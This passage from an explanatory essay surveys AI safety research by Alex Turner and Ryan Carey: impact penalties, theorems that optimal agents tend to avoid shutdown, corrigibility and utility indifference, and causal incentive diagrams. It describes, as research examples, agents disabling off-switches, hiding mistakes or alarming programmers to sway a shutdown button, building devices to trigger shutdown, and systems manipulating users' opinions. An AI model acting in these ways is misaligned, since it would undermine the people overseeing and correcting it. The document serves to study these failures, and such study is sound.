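where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it should be.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could earn 10 on each after doing nothing. An action raises the first to 14 and lowers the second to 6. Each change counts as 4, because increases and decreases count equally. The penalty is 8 out of a possible 20, or 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the value in most of the experiments, an action that earns a task reward of 1 is worth about 0.73 after the penalty.

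Penalizing an agent for becoming more capable discourages it from avoiding shutdown. If an agent will be switched off unless it intervenes, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal. Hiding from the technician would increase its ability to achieve nearly all goals, which a penalty for gains discourages but a penalty for losses alone would not. The agent also has no reason to switch itself off when nobody else intends to, because that would be penalized as a large loss.

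The definition of doing nothing also matters. Suppose a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. If it is penalized for differences from a world in which it never acted, the penalty continues as long as the vase is intact, so the robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Turner and his co-authors instead made a new comparison between acting and not acting at each step, which removes this incentive.

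The fix creates a problem, which Daniel Filan raised in a 2021 interview with Turner on AXRP. In the example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the new comparison, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized for closing the door. Turner had no clean solution. The method does not distinguish the wind from a person responding to what the agent did, and people's responses were the main thing he had wanted the agent to leave alone.

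### From the forum post to the paper

Turner had introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) in a long forum post in 2018, where he made much bolder claims than those in the paper. He presented the method as a definition of low impact that might also weaken three of the drives Omohundro had predicted in advanced AI: self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. The penalty was an average over every computable utility function, which no computer could calculate. The agent had an "impact budget", measured in multiples of the impact of making one paperclip. Turner proved that an agent with a small enough budget would let people switch it off, and he judged that the method satisfied every item on a long list of desirable properties. He did not claim that it was ready for a highly capable AI, but he would have been surprised if the central idea were wrong.

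One forum reader doubted that such an agent could do anything useful, arguing that it is hard for any measure to ignore human values, prevent every catastrophe and still permit useful work. Another pointed out that the agent cannot tell a shutdown button, which it should respect, from an ordinary obstacle, which it may need to remove. A third found the proof of the first theorem unclear and gave a simpler one.

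The paper replaced the budget, the paperclips and the infinite set of goals with a finite set of auxiliary rewards and a factory robot. The robot's designers write a reward function, watch what the robot does, and revise the function to correct their mistakes. An agent that has kept its options open can still do well under the revised version. The paper also replaced the theorem about shutdown with a more modest one, that a standard learning algorithm will converge on the penalized reward. It kept the claim about shutdown as an informal argument and an experiment. A reviewer who had never thought about superintelligence could judge all of this, and the experiments could show that parts of it were wrong.

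### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The experiments used five small gridworlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. In four of them it should reach a goal, or accept shutdown, without a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it;
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth;
- disabling its off-switch;
- stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

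In the remaining world, the agent should save a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back on. The agent received no information about which effects were bad, only 30 random auxiliary rewards. Turner and his co-authors compared the full method with weaker versions of it and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent only for making states harder to reach.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
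|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
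| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version of AUP without a model failed on the off-switch because it looked only one step ahead. One step after doing nothing, the agent could still disable the switch, so its abilities had hardly fallen. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch immediately incurs a penalty of 1. If the comparison were with actual shutdown, the penalty would be $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. Full AUP came closer to that comparison by simulating nine steps, which required a perfect model of its world.

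Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it compared actions step by step and penalized gains, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for measuring ability instead of reachability. Their more surprising finding was that five random rewards were enough to protect the crate. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, they would have needed an enormous number of them.

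Nobody knew whether AUP would work outside tiny gridworlds with dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test with billions of states, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to such large, changing worlds. The next year, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

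Random rewards would have taken too long to learn there. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent's task was to create or remove cells of certain colours. The experimenters scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which its task reward ignored. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

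| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells, easy | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

A much cruder rule, which penalized the agent for any difference from the starting position, also did well in the three tasks where little moved by itself. In two of them, the agent disturbed fewer green cells than AUP, though it earned less reward. AUP had its clearest advantage in the fourth task, where the environment kept changing by itself. This made the agent with the cruder rule wander about and usually earn no reward.

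In the gridworlds, more auxiliary rewards had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife the results with four and eight rewards surprised the experimenters and remained unexplained. When they raised $\lambda$ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They also tested agents mainly on the levels used for training. An agent can still do damage while it learns.

By 2021 Turner had lost confidence in AUP as a way to control very capable AI. He said on AXRP that even if somebody found a reliable way to set how much impact an AI has, competing firms would each have a reason to set it a little higher. The penalty also does little to stop an agent from manipulating people. AUP is still in use for limited systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ as results come in. This gives a statistical guarantee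 on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

### Instrumental convergence as a theorem

Turner told AXRP that although AUP worked well, when he wrote the first paper he had no formal account of why protecting random goals should protect the things people care about. He began the next paper to find one. Small examples led him to the old argument that if many goals depend on the same means, an agent that loses those means becomes worse at nearly everything, so one random goal can stand in for the rest.

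Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence, from 2012, was more general than Omohundro's list of drives. He held that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue them. Critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thought that fears of power-seeking machines came from attributing human instincts to them.

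Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already tried to settle part of this at MIRI, in the workshop paper "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" (2016). Their toy universe consists of regions that contain resources, and the agent's utility is a sum over the regions. Suppose an agent wants to build things in one region and doesn't care about a forest in another. If it can spend two units of resources to extract five from the forest, it strips the forest because it gains three units for building. The model makes the argument precise, but it assumes what counts as a resource and that resources are useful, so it does little to explain why so many goals should require the same things.

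Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from a Markov decision process with no reward function and asked what most reward functions would favour. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Take a probability distribution over reward functions. Let $\bar{V}(s)$ be the best value that the agent can get from state $s$, averaged over that distribution, and let $\bar{R}(s)$ be the average reward for $s$ itself. Then

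$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\big(\bar{V}(s) - \bar{R}(s)\big).$$

The formula subtracts $\bar{R}(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose every state in the hypothetical office robot's world has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that is off stays off, so its expected reward per step is ½, and so is its POWER. From the hall, it can go to either the kitchen or the library and stay there, so it gets the better of two random rewards, which averages ⅔. A third room would raise this to ¾. The definition does not involve resources, and the robot has more POWER in the hall simply because it has more choices there.

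These figures depend on the distribution. If the only possible goal is to be off, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most" without choosing a particular distribution, by swapping rewards between states. A reward function's "orbit" contains every function that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if it is true for at least half of the functions in every orbit.

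The proof for shutdown is short when the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run:

1. Take any reward function under which being off is the best end state.
2. Swap the reward for being off with the reward for the library.
3. The library is now the best end state, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown.
4. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many members of the family favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it.

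Suppose an agent has four possible end states: off, kitchen, library and workshop. Reaching any of the three rooms requires avoiding shutdown. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in $4! = 24$ ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so three quarters of the reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

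Turner and colleagues proved the general result for any environment in which one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. They applied it to the video game Pac-Man with the usual score removed. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and the game stays on its final screen forever. If he goes right, he can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, although few of them relate to eating pellets.

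Optimal policies do not always seek POWER. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. Taking a moment to upgrade the device would add the missing place, but for most goals it would only cause a delay. In a small example in the paper, one state has more POWER than another (¾ against ⅔) but lies on the best route for only a third of reward functions. The theorem applies most clearly when the agent must permanently give up one set of outcomes to reach another, as with shutdown.

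### Agents that are not optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and picks an outcome. The procedure is "retargetable" if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

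Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he dies. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit gives a utility function under which he survives. Each utility function that leads to death therefore has two partners that lead to survival, and no two functions that lead to death share a partner. In general, if every utility function that leads to $A$ has $n$ separate partners that lead to $B$, at least $n$ times as many utility functions lead to $B$ as lead to $A$. For the four end states above, $n = 3$.

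The result covers a simple learner that tries each of five opening moves in the game Montezuma's Revenge, estimates their rewards and then picks the one that looks best. At least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose one of the other four moves as lead it to go down the ladder. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always goes down, because that procedure is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argued that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, since developers want systems they can direct to many tasks. They speculated that such training may therefore produce agents that take power from people.

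### Objections to the theorems

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned the focus on optimal policies, since a theorem about perfect agents may tell us little about agents people can build. Turner and colleagues partly conceded the point. Their definition absurdly implies that a person has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. They offered a version of POWER that counts only policies the agent knows how to find. The work on retargetable agents is a better answer because it replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, though it does not show that the large networks companies now train meet that condition.

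The definition of "most" is a more serious weakness. It counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers do not choose among them at random. They try to write rewards that make a system useful and easy to correct, and these could all come from the quarter that favours accepting shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and replied that such reward functions may be hard to find. That is plausible, but the theorem shows only what happens if people choose carelessly. It does not establish that these functions are hard to find, or how much care is needed to choose one.

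The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to the leading theorems of this kind in "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show" (2024). He questioned whether such results justify the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. Much more would have to be shown, because an agent can keep its options open without taking anything from anyone, as the office robot does by going into the hall. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek it. Their model has one agent and a fixed environment, so it cannot represent a conflict over who is in control. It does support the narrower claim, important to alignment researchers, that an agent with ordinary goals and no survival instinct can resist shutdown.

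Turner later became one of the theory's sharper critics. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli warned that reward does not necessarily become the goal of the system it trains. During training, reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded action. A robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee might come to value coffee, approval, the route to the kitchen or several of these. In October 2024 Turner wrote that his papers had wrongly treated reward as the agent's goal, and that he sometimes imagined retracting the paper on optimal policies because it might mislead people about what training produces. If he is right, the mathematics still holds for an agent that maximizes some function, but we cannot learn which goals trained systems will have by counting reward functions.

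This criticism applies less to the theorem about retargetable procedures. Turner and Tadepalli treated the reward function as one possible setting of a training process. Their condition concerns whether changing that setting redirects the trained system's behavior, whatever goal it has acquired.

### What steered the choice of problem

When he finished his doctorate, Turner wrote *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), much of which is about his mistakes. He had worried about upvotes and about leaving any opening for criticism in his posts. When a respected person wrote something confusing, he assumed he had misread it. He also studied analysis, topology and other subjects partly because he felt he had to know as much as people such as Yudkowsky and Christiano. He posted notes on this study to LessWrong as he worked through textbooks from MIRI's research guide.

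Turner also blamed his taste in problems. In the summer of 2019 Filan suggested that he write out a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt unready and went back to questions with clear boundaries, because "it felt good to knock out new theorems". He later counted 281 theorems in his dissertation. In retrospect he thought he should have stopped working on side effects and power-seeking much sooner, and he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", though he remained proud of the work.

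Academic publishing also favored problems that yield a definition, a theorem and an experiment over sketches of everything that could go wrong. Turner had been poor at writing papers when he started, but by the end NeurIPS had selected two of his for spotlight presentations. The university did not make him hide his motives, however. The AUP paper is about factory robots, but the dissertation opens with two ways humanity could lose control of its future and puts the chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. Turner wrote that he had fought to keep its tone focused on those dangers.

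Turner's regrets depend partly on what he believed in 2022. That spring Quintin Pope, another doctoral student at Oregon State, had persuaded him of a different theory, which starts from how people develop values. Turner suspected that he had admitted his doubts about older methods only once he had a new reason for hope. Pope was also much less worried about catastrophe than Turner had been in his dissertation. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024), Pope put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1%.

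In a comment on the retrospective, someone who had also given up research on impact measures asked why Turner wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Turner doubted that anyone would ever say alignment would have gone unsolved without his work on power-seeking. The commenter thought someone might, because other researchers could build on the theorems to design systems with no incentive to seek power. The commenter had also often sent researchers at DeepMind to the paper on optimal policies, and found a formal NeurIPS paper a much better reference for them than Omohundro's essay. The paper brought an argument from the forums to machine learning researchers, whether or not it helps anyone build a safer system.

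Habryka, whose team ran the forums, had made a similar distinction when he recommended a grant for Turner. He thought research on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems, and said he was endorsing how Turner worked, not the direction of his research. The grant still helped keep Turner on that subject. At the end of 2022, Turner switched to experiments on neural networks, partly because he was tired of arguing on LessWrong and partly because Critch had convinced him that such arguments achieve little. He now works at Google DeepMind and writes in his forum profile that he seldom uses the site.

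## Shutdown and incentives: Ryan Carey from MIRI to Oxford

Ryan Carey worked at MIRI before his doctorate, whereas Turner brought alignment into a doctorate he had begun on another subject. One of the three main parts of Carey's Oxford thesis concerns how to build a capable machine that lets people switch it off, a problem that MIRI's researchers had posed. Between MIRI and his doctorate under Robin Evans, Carey interned at OpenAI and then led FHI's AI safety team from 2019. MATS also credits him with founding the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

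### The shutdown problem

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010), who worked at FHI, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The threat would not make a very capable AI safe, because the AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wondered what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

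*Corrigibility* (2015) made this a general research problem. Soares, Fallenstein and a third MIRI researcher wrote it with Armstrong. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent has reasons to resist. It should also avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures and make sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible.

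They rejected two obvious solutions. The first was to penalize deception, but an agent with the wrong goals would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for methods that the designers' definition of deception did not cover. The second was to leave the agent uncertain about its goals. An agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

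Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent

- shuts down if they press the button;
- has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it;
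- has no incentive to make them press it;
- builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise maximizes $U_N$.

The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. To see why it fails, suppose that normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can change this probability by doing its normal work slightly worse, so that normal operation is worth 9. It can either hide its mistakes, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or alarm the programmers, which raises it to 0.9. The table gives the agent's expected utility.

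| Value of shutting down | Do neither | Hide mistakes | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if it values shutting down about as much as continuing. If it values shutting down too highly, it may deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press the button.

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a version of Armstrong's idea that keeps the two values equal automatically. If the programmers press the button, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a compensation that depends on its first action $a_1$:

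$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

They proved that this agent shuts down when told to, and that it will not sacrifice any normal utility just to change the probability that someone presses the button. But until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if nobody ever will, which causes two failures.

An agent running a construction project might write the software for its heavy machinery. If making the machinery stop on command takes any extra effort, the agent will not make that effort, however heavily $U_S$ penalizes the result, because the compensation cancels the penalty.

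In the other failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected payoff from watching the toss is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays up only after heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ is 10. The agent gets 10 after heads, and after tails it gets compensation that brings its expected total to 10, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach the button might threaten or harm people whenever it has bad luck, to make them press it.

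Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but expected the machinery problem to be harder. They left the shutdown problem "wide-open". Philosophers have since questioned the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defended machines that have shutdown as their goal, since one that learned to escape human control would turn itself off. *Corrigibility* warns that such a machine might manipulate people into shutting it down, a danger Goldstein considered less serious. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also drops the requirement, on the grounds that an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

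### An assistance game with a bug

CHAI's assistance game (originally called CIRL), in which a robot learns what a person wants, seemed to offer a way around these difficulties. The robot would obey a shutdown command because the command is evidence about the person's wishes. With MIRI's support, Carey (2017) tested this argument in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* by asking what happens if the robot's reward function contains a programming error.

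In Carey's example, the person's wishes depend on a number $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. One time in ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The person can tell the robot which action to take, and a working robot learns $\theta$ from this advice. A faulty robot can learn $\theta$ too, but if $\theta$ is 1, it concludes that the risky action is worth 54.

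Only 5% of cases combine a faulty robot with $\theta = 1$, but they reduce the average result by $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$. The other cases add at most $0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 = 1.45$, so the person would be better off without the robot. Carey then added a shutdown button that the robot reaches after choosing the risky action but before the harm occurs.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | A faulty robot ignores it |
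| The robot must obey the button | The person can get 0.9 on average |
| The robot must obey, but can avoid the button | A faulty robot avoids it |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | Even a working robot shuts down, so nobody gains anything |
| The robot gets as much for shutting down as for continuing | The button works if avoiding it costs the robot something, and fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain |

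The figure of 0.9 comes from telling the robot to take the safe action, and to shut down if it takes the risky one. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0.

The example shows that earlier guarantees for assistance games depend on the robot having a correct model of human preferences. That is a serious weakness, because people need a shutdown button most when the designers have made a mistake. The example does not show that such bugs are common, and Carey chose payoffs that make a rare one disastrous. He proposed a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, in a system with no incentive to remove or get around it. He thought this was feasible within an assistance game but did not construct such a system.

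Carey compares the paper's robots with the requirements in *Corrigibility* and thanks Soares for comments, so the paper clearly draws on MIRI's work. He presented it at CHAI in 2018, giving the researchers whose model he criticized a chance to respond.

Learning can also fail when the reward function has no bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot always identify a person's goal, however rationally the person acts. For example, if someone who wants tea boils a kettle, the robot cannot rule out that they want coffee, because boiling one is also the best first step towards coffee.

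### From worked examples to causal diagrams

Carey's method changed at FHI. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), he recalled talking in 2019 with Tom Everitt, formerly of Hutter's group, about Judea Pearl's causal models and how they might apply to AI safety. Everitt and three others wrote the earliest paper on the Causal Incentives Working Group's list, which is about agents that make a single decision. Carey was not an author, so Everitt had probably begun using causal diagrams before Carey joined the project.

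Pearl's models distinguish seeing something from bringing it about. Suppose a sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should be 90% sure that the sprinkler is on. But someone who plants healthy turf learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 50%. Pearl writes the two results as

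$$P(\text{on} \mid \text{healthy}) = 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{on} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{healthy})) = 0.5.$$

A causal diagram represents the difference with an arrow from the sprinkler to the grass.

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a causal model. Some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, others for its utility and the rest for facts about its environment. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Influence diagrams and causal models both came from outside MIRI and the forums. Decision analysts had used influence diagrams for decades to help people make better choices, and the statistician Philip Dawid had combined them with causal models in 2002.

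The change of method let Carey prove more general results. In his 2017 paper, he had to specify a set of numbers for every game, whereas a diagram can rule out an incentive for every set of numbers consistent with its arrows. The new method also connected safety with fairness, which other researchers had already defined in causal terms. In one example from the thesis, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high schools. If race affects which school a student attends, every optimal predictor may respond indirectly to race, even without data on it.

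### The recommender that changes its users

The central concept in this work is the instrumental control incentive. An agent has one if it gains utility by influencing some variable $W$. Let $W_d$ be the value that $W$ would have if the agent made a different decision $d$, and let $U_{W_d}$ be the agent's utility if $W$ took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some alternative $d$ gives

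$$\mathbb{E}[U_{W_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

where both averages take account of what the agent knows when it decides.

Carey's main example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The table gives invented numbers of clicks per hundred posts for a user who starts with mild opinions. Balanced posts leave those opinions unchanged, while inflammatory posts make the user angry.

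| Posts | Clicks if opinions stay mild | Clicks with the opinions the posts produce |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30 | 30 |
| Inflammatory | 20 | 60 |

The system shows inflammatory posts and gets 60 clicks. If it showed the same posts but the user kept the opinions that balanced posts would have produced, it would get only 20. The other 40 clicks come from changing the user's opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

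A designer can look for such incentives without knowing the numbers. Carey and his co-authors proved that a diagram with one decision permits an instrumental control incentive on $W$ exactly when it contains a directed path

$$\text{decision} \to \dots \to W \to \dots \to \text{utility}.$$

If no such path exists, the agent either can't affect $W$ or can't gain by affecting it, so replacing $W$ with $W_d$ makes no difference. If a path exists, the variables can be defined so that the incentive arises. For example, the agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies that choice, and the utility equals the copied number. The optimal choice is 1, and resetting $W$ to the value it would have had after a choice of 0 reduces the utility to 0.

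The recommender's diagram contains the path from posts through opinions to clicks. To remove it, Carey proposed rewarding the system for the clicks its posts would receive if the user held the opinions that harmless posts would have produced. In the example, balanced posts now earn 30 and inflammatory posts 20, so the system shows balanced ones. Posts still affect the user's real opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward.

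This gives the system no incentive to manipulate opinions, but it can still change them by accident. A designer could instead penalize any change in opinions, much as Turner's method penalizes changes in what an agent can achieve. The system's utility would then depend on opinions, so it would have an incentive to hold them steady. It might then suppress other people's political content, which a designer worried about extremism may or may not want. Nobody can observe hypothetical clicks directly, but other researchers have estimated them, under some assumptions, from gradual changes in users' behaviour.

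Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example in which whether the diagram shows an incentive depends on how the modeller describes the agent. A common type of learning program estimates the future reward of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent, it may gain by influencing its future surroundings. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, any influence on the future is a side effect, and the incentive disappears from the diagram. The physical system is the same in both cases and can do the same harm.

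### Christiano's doubts

Christiano had raised wider doubts when answering readers' questions online. He thought it useful to get researchers in reinforcement learning to consider incentives formally, but he expected most systems that people want to deploy to have troubling control incentives, so testing for them would not help anyone choose among systems. People would need to know how a particular agent responds to its incentives, and once they knew that, they might have little use for the general framework. He also thought the diagrams missed important cases. For example, one AI might predict the world while another acts to influence those predictions, and together they could have an incentive to manipulate the world that neither has alone.

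Carey agreed with most of the facts but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He replied that nobody could remove every control incentive, but researchers might show how to remove one for a particular variable, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, or prove that this is impossible under realistic assumptions. He hoped diagrams with several agents would cover cases like Christiano's. He also admitted that the group had done little on safety itself in the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit within doctorates. This is unusually direct evidence that doctoral study influenced the choice of problem.

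### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) took up the work on shutdown that Carey had hoped for. They described a family of diagrams that the thesis calls shutdown games. The agent makes a decision, the human asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the agent decides how to respond. The next node records whether the agent and any other agents it has created have really shut down. The last node is the human's utility. Unlike the 2015 model, the diagram represents what the human wants separately from the agent's goal.

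Their example is a future chatbot that its developers have trained to keep people talking. Some users benefit from the conversation, while others would be better off if it ended. The chatbot might persuade them to stay, or open a new window after they ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt identified three conditions that together protect the user:

- Obedience: the system always shuts down when the human asks it to.
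- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- Caution: shutting the system down does no harm on average, so its expected utility is at least 0.

Without the caution condition, a system could satisfy the other two by making itself indispensable. If it ran an electricity network that would fail without it, a vigilant human might never ask it to stop.

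The proof considers what the human knows when deciding whether to ask for shutdown. If continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks and an obedient system stops. Otherwise, continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping. Averaged over all these situations,

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{shutdown}}] \ge 0.$$

The last step follows from caution.

Part of this work began on a forum, where Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because such systems would not obstruct them even if people's goals were different. In a comment, Dennis, a doctoral student at CHAI, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt proved a limited version of this idea, showing that a system is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it would not obstruct the human after any change in the human's goals that leaves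 them vigilant.

For example, a chatbot could trick every user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they ask. If it guesses their wishes correctly, users do as well as they would with an honest, obedient chatbot. But a user who only wanted it to follow instructions would be worse off than if it had shut down.

The new definition leaves out part of what MIRI meant by corrigibility. The 2015 paper says that an agent should not try to deceive people, while the 2023 definition covers only the agent's behaviour and its consequences. The newer definition is easier to test because nobody has to look inside the system or assume that it maximizes utility. However, a system that manipulated people into giving it more computing power might still satisfy all three conditions if it also cured cancer, because the benefits would outweigh the harm.

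Carey and Everitt then compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | When it meets the conditions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Under strong assumptions, and only for shutdown requests that can occur in normal use | It may build machines that do not shut down |
| Causal indifference | If an obedient policy exists and ignoring its influence on the request keeps the human vigilant and the agent cautious | It may not keep the human informed |
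| Assistance game | In limited cases, including those where the agent learns exactly what the human wants | It may ignore a request if its model of the human is wrong |
| Constrained optimization | Whenever some policy meets all three | It needs to know the human's utility function |

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed causal indifference. The agent plans both for receiving a shutdown request and for not receiving one, but ignores any effect it could have on which happens. In the coin example, the arm becomes worthless because heads still comes up half the time if somebody fixes the button in place. The agent also has a reason to make its machinery stop on command, since it plans for a world in which the command arrives. Taylor's method addresses both failures of the earlier approach, including the one Soares and colleagues had expected to be harder.

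Carey and Everitt's own proposal, constrained optimization, searches only among policies that satisfy the three conditions, so its guarantee follows from the definition. They acknowledged that vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human. If designers knew that, they could tell the system to pursue it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. They suggested partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or using Turner's penalty to favour actions with small effects. None of these ensures the perfect vigilance that the theorem requires.

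### Carey's assessment of the thesis

In the concluding chapter, Carey judged that the thesis had succeeded in organizing safety problems that researchers had treated separately. He considered its practical use only a partial success, with few follow-ups. One group had applied a version of the incentive concept to language models, and another had reduced how much a simulated recommender changed its users' preferences. To remove an incentive, designers need causal knowledge that they often lack, and user data can be expensive. Everitt and Jon Richens had proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Carey replied that real systems are not that general, and that whatever they have learned may be spread across millions of numerical weights, where designers can't easily read it.

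The path test also shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. A recommender that gains one click in a million by changing users' opinions has the same diagram as one that gains most of its clicks that way. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to compare the same user at the same moment with and without changed opinions, which no experiment can do. These limits support much of what Christiano had said.

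Carey advised future researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop the concepts first and then look for applications. His thesis contains both approaches. The chapter on shutdown starts from MIRI's problem. In another chapter, Carey, Evans and Sanghack Lee study when a diagram can show that an observation is useless to an agent that forgets some of what it knew. They made progress on this difficult question, but Carey described the topic as "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety.

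### The working group and later research

Carey and Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, according to FHI, and its first members included researchers from the University of Toronto. By 2023, when Carey, Fox and Everitt gave the conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, the group had members at DeepMind, Oxford, Imperial College London and several other universities. Everitt, Fox and colleagues also brought the group's results back to the forums, explaining the incentive concepts in a post on the Alignment Forum.

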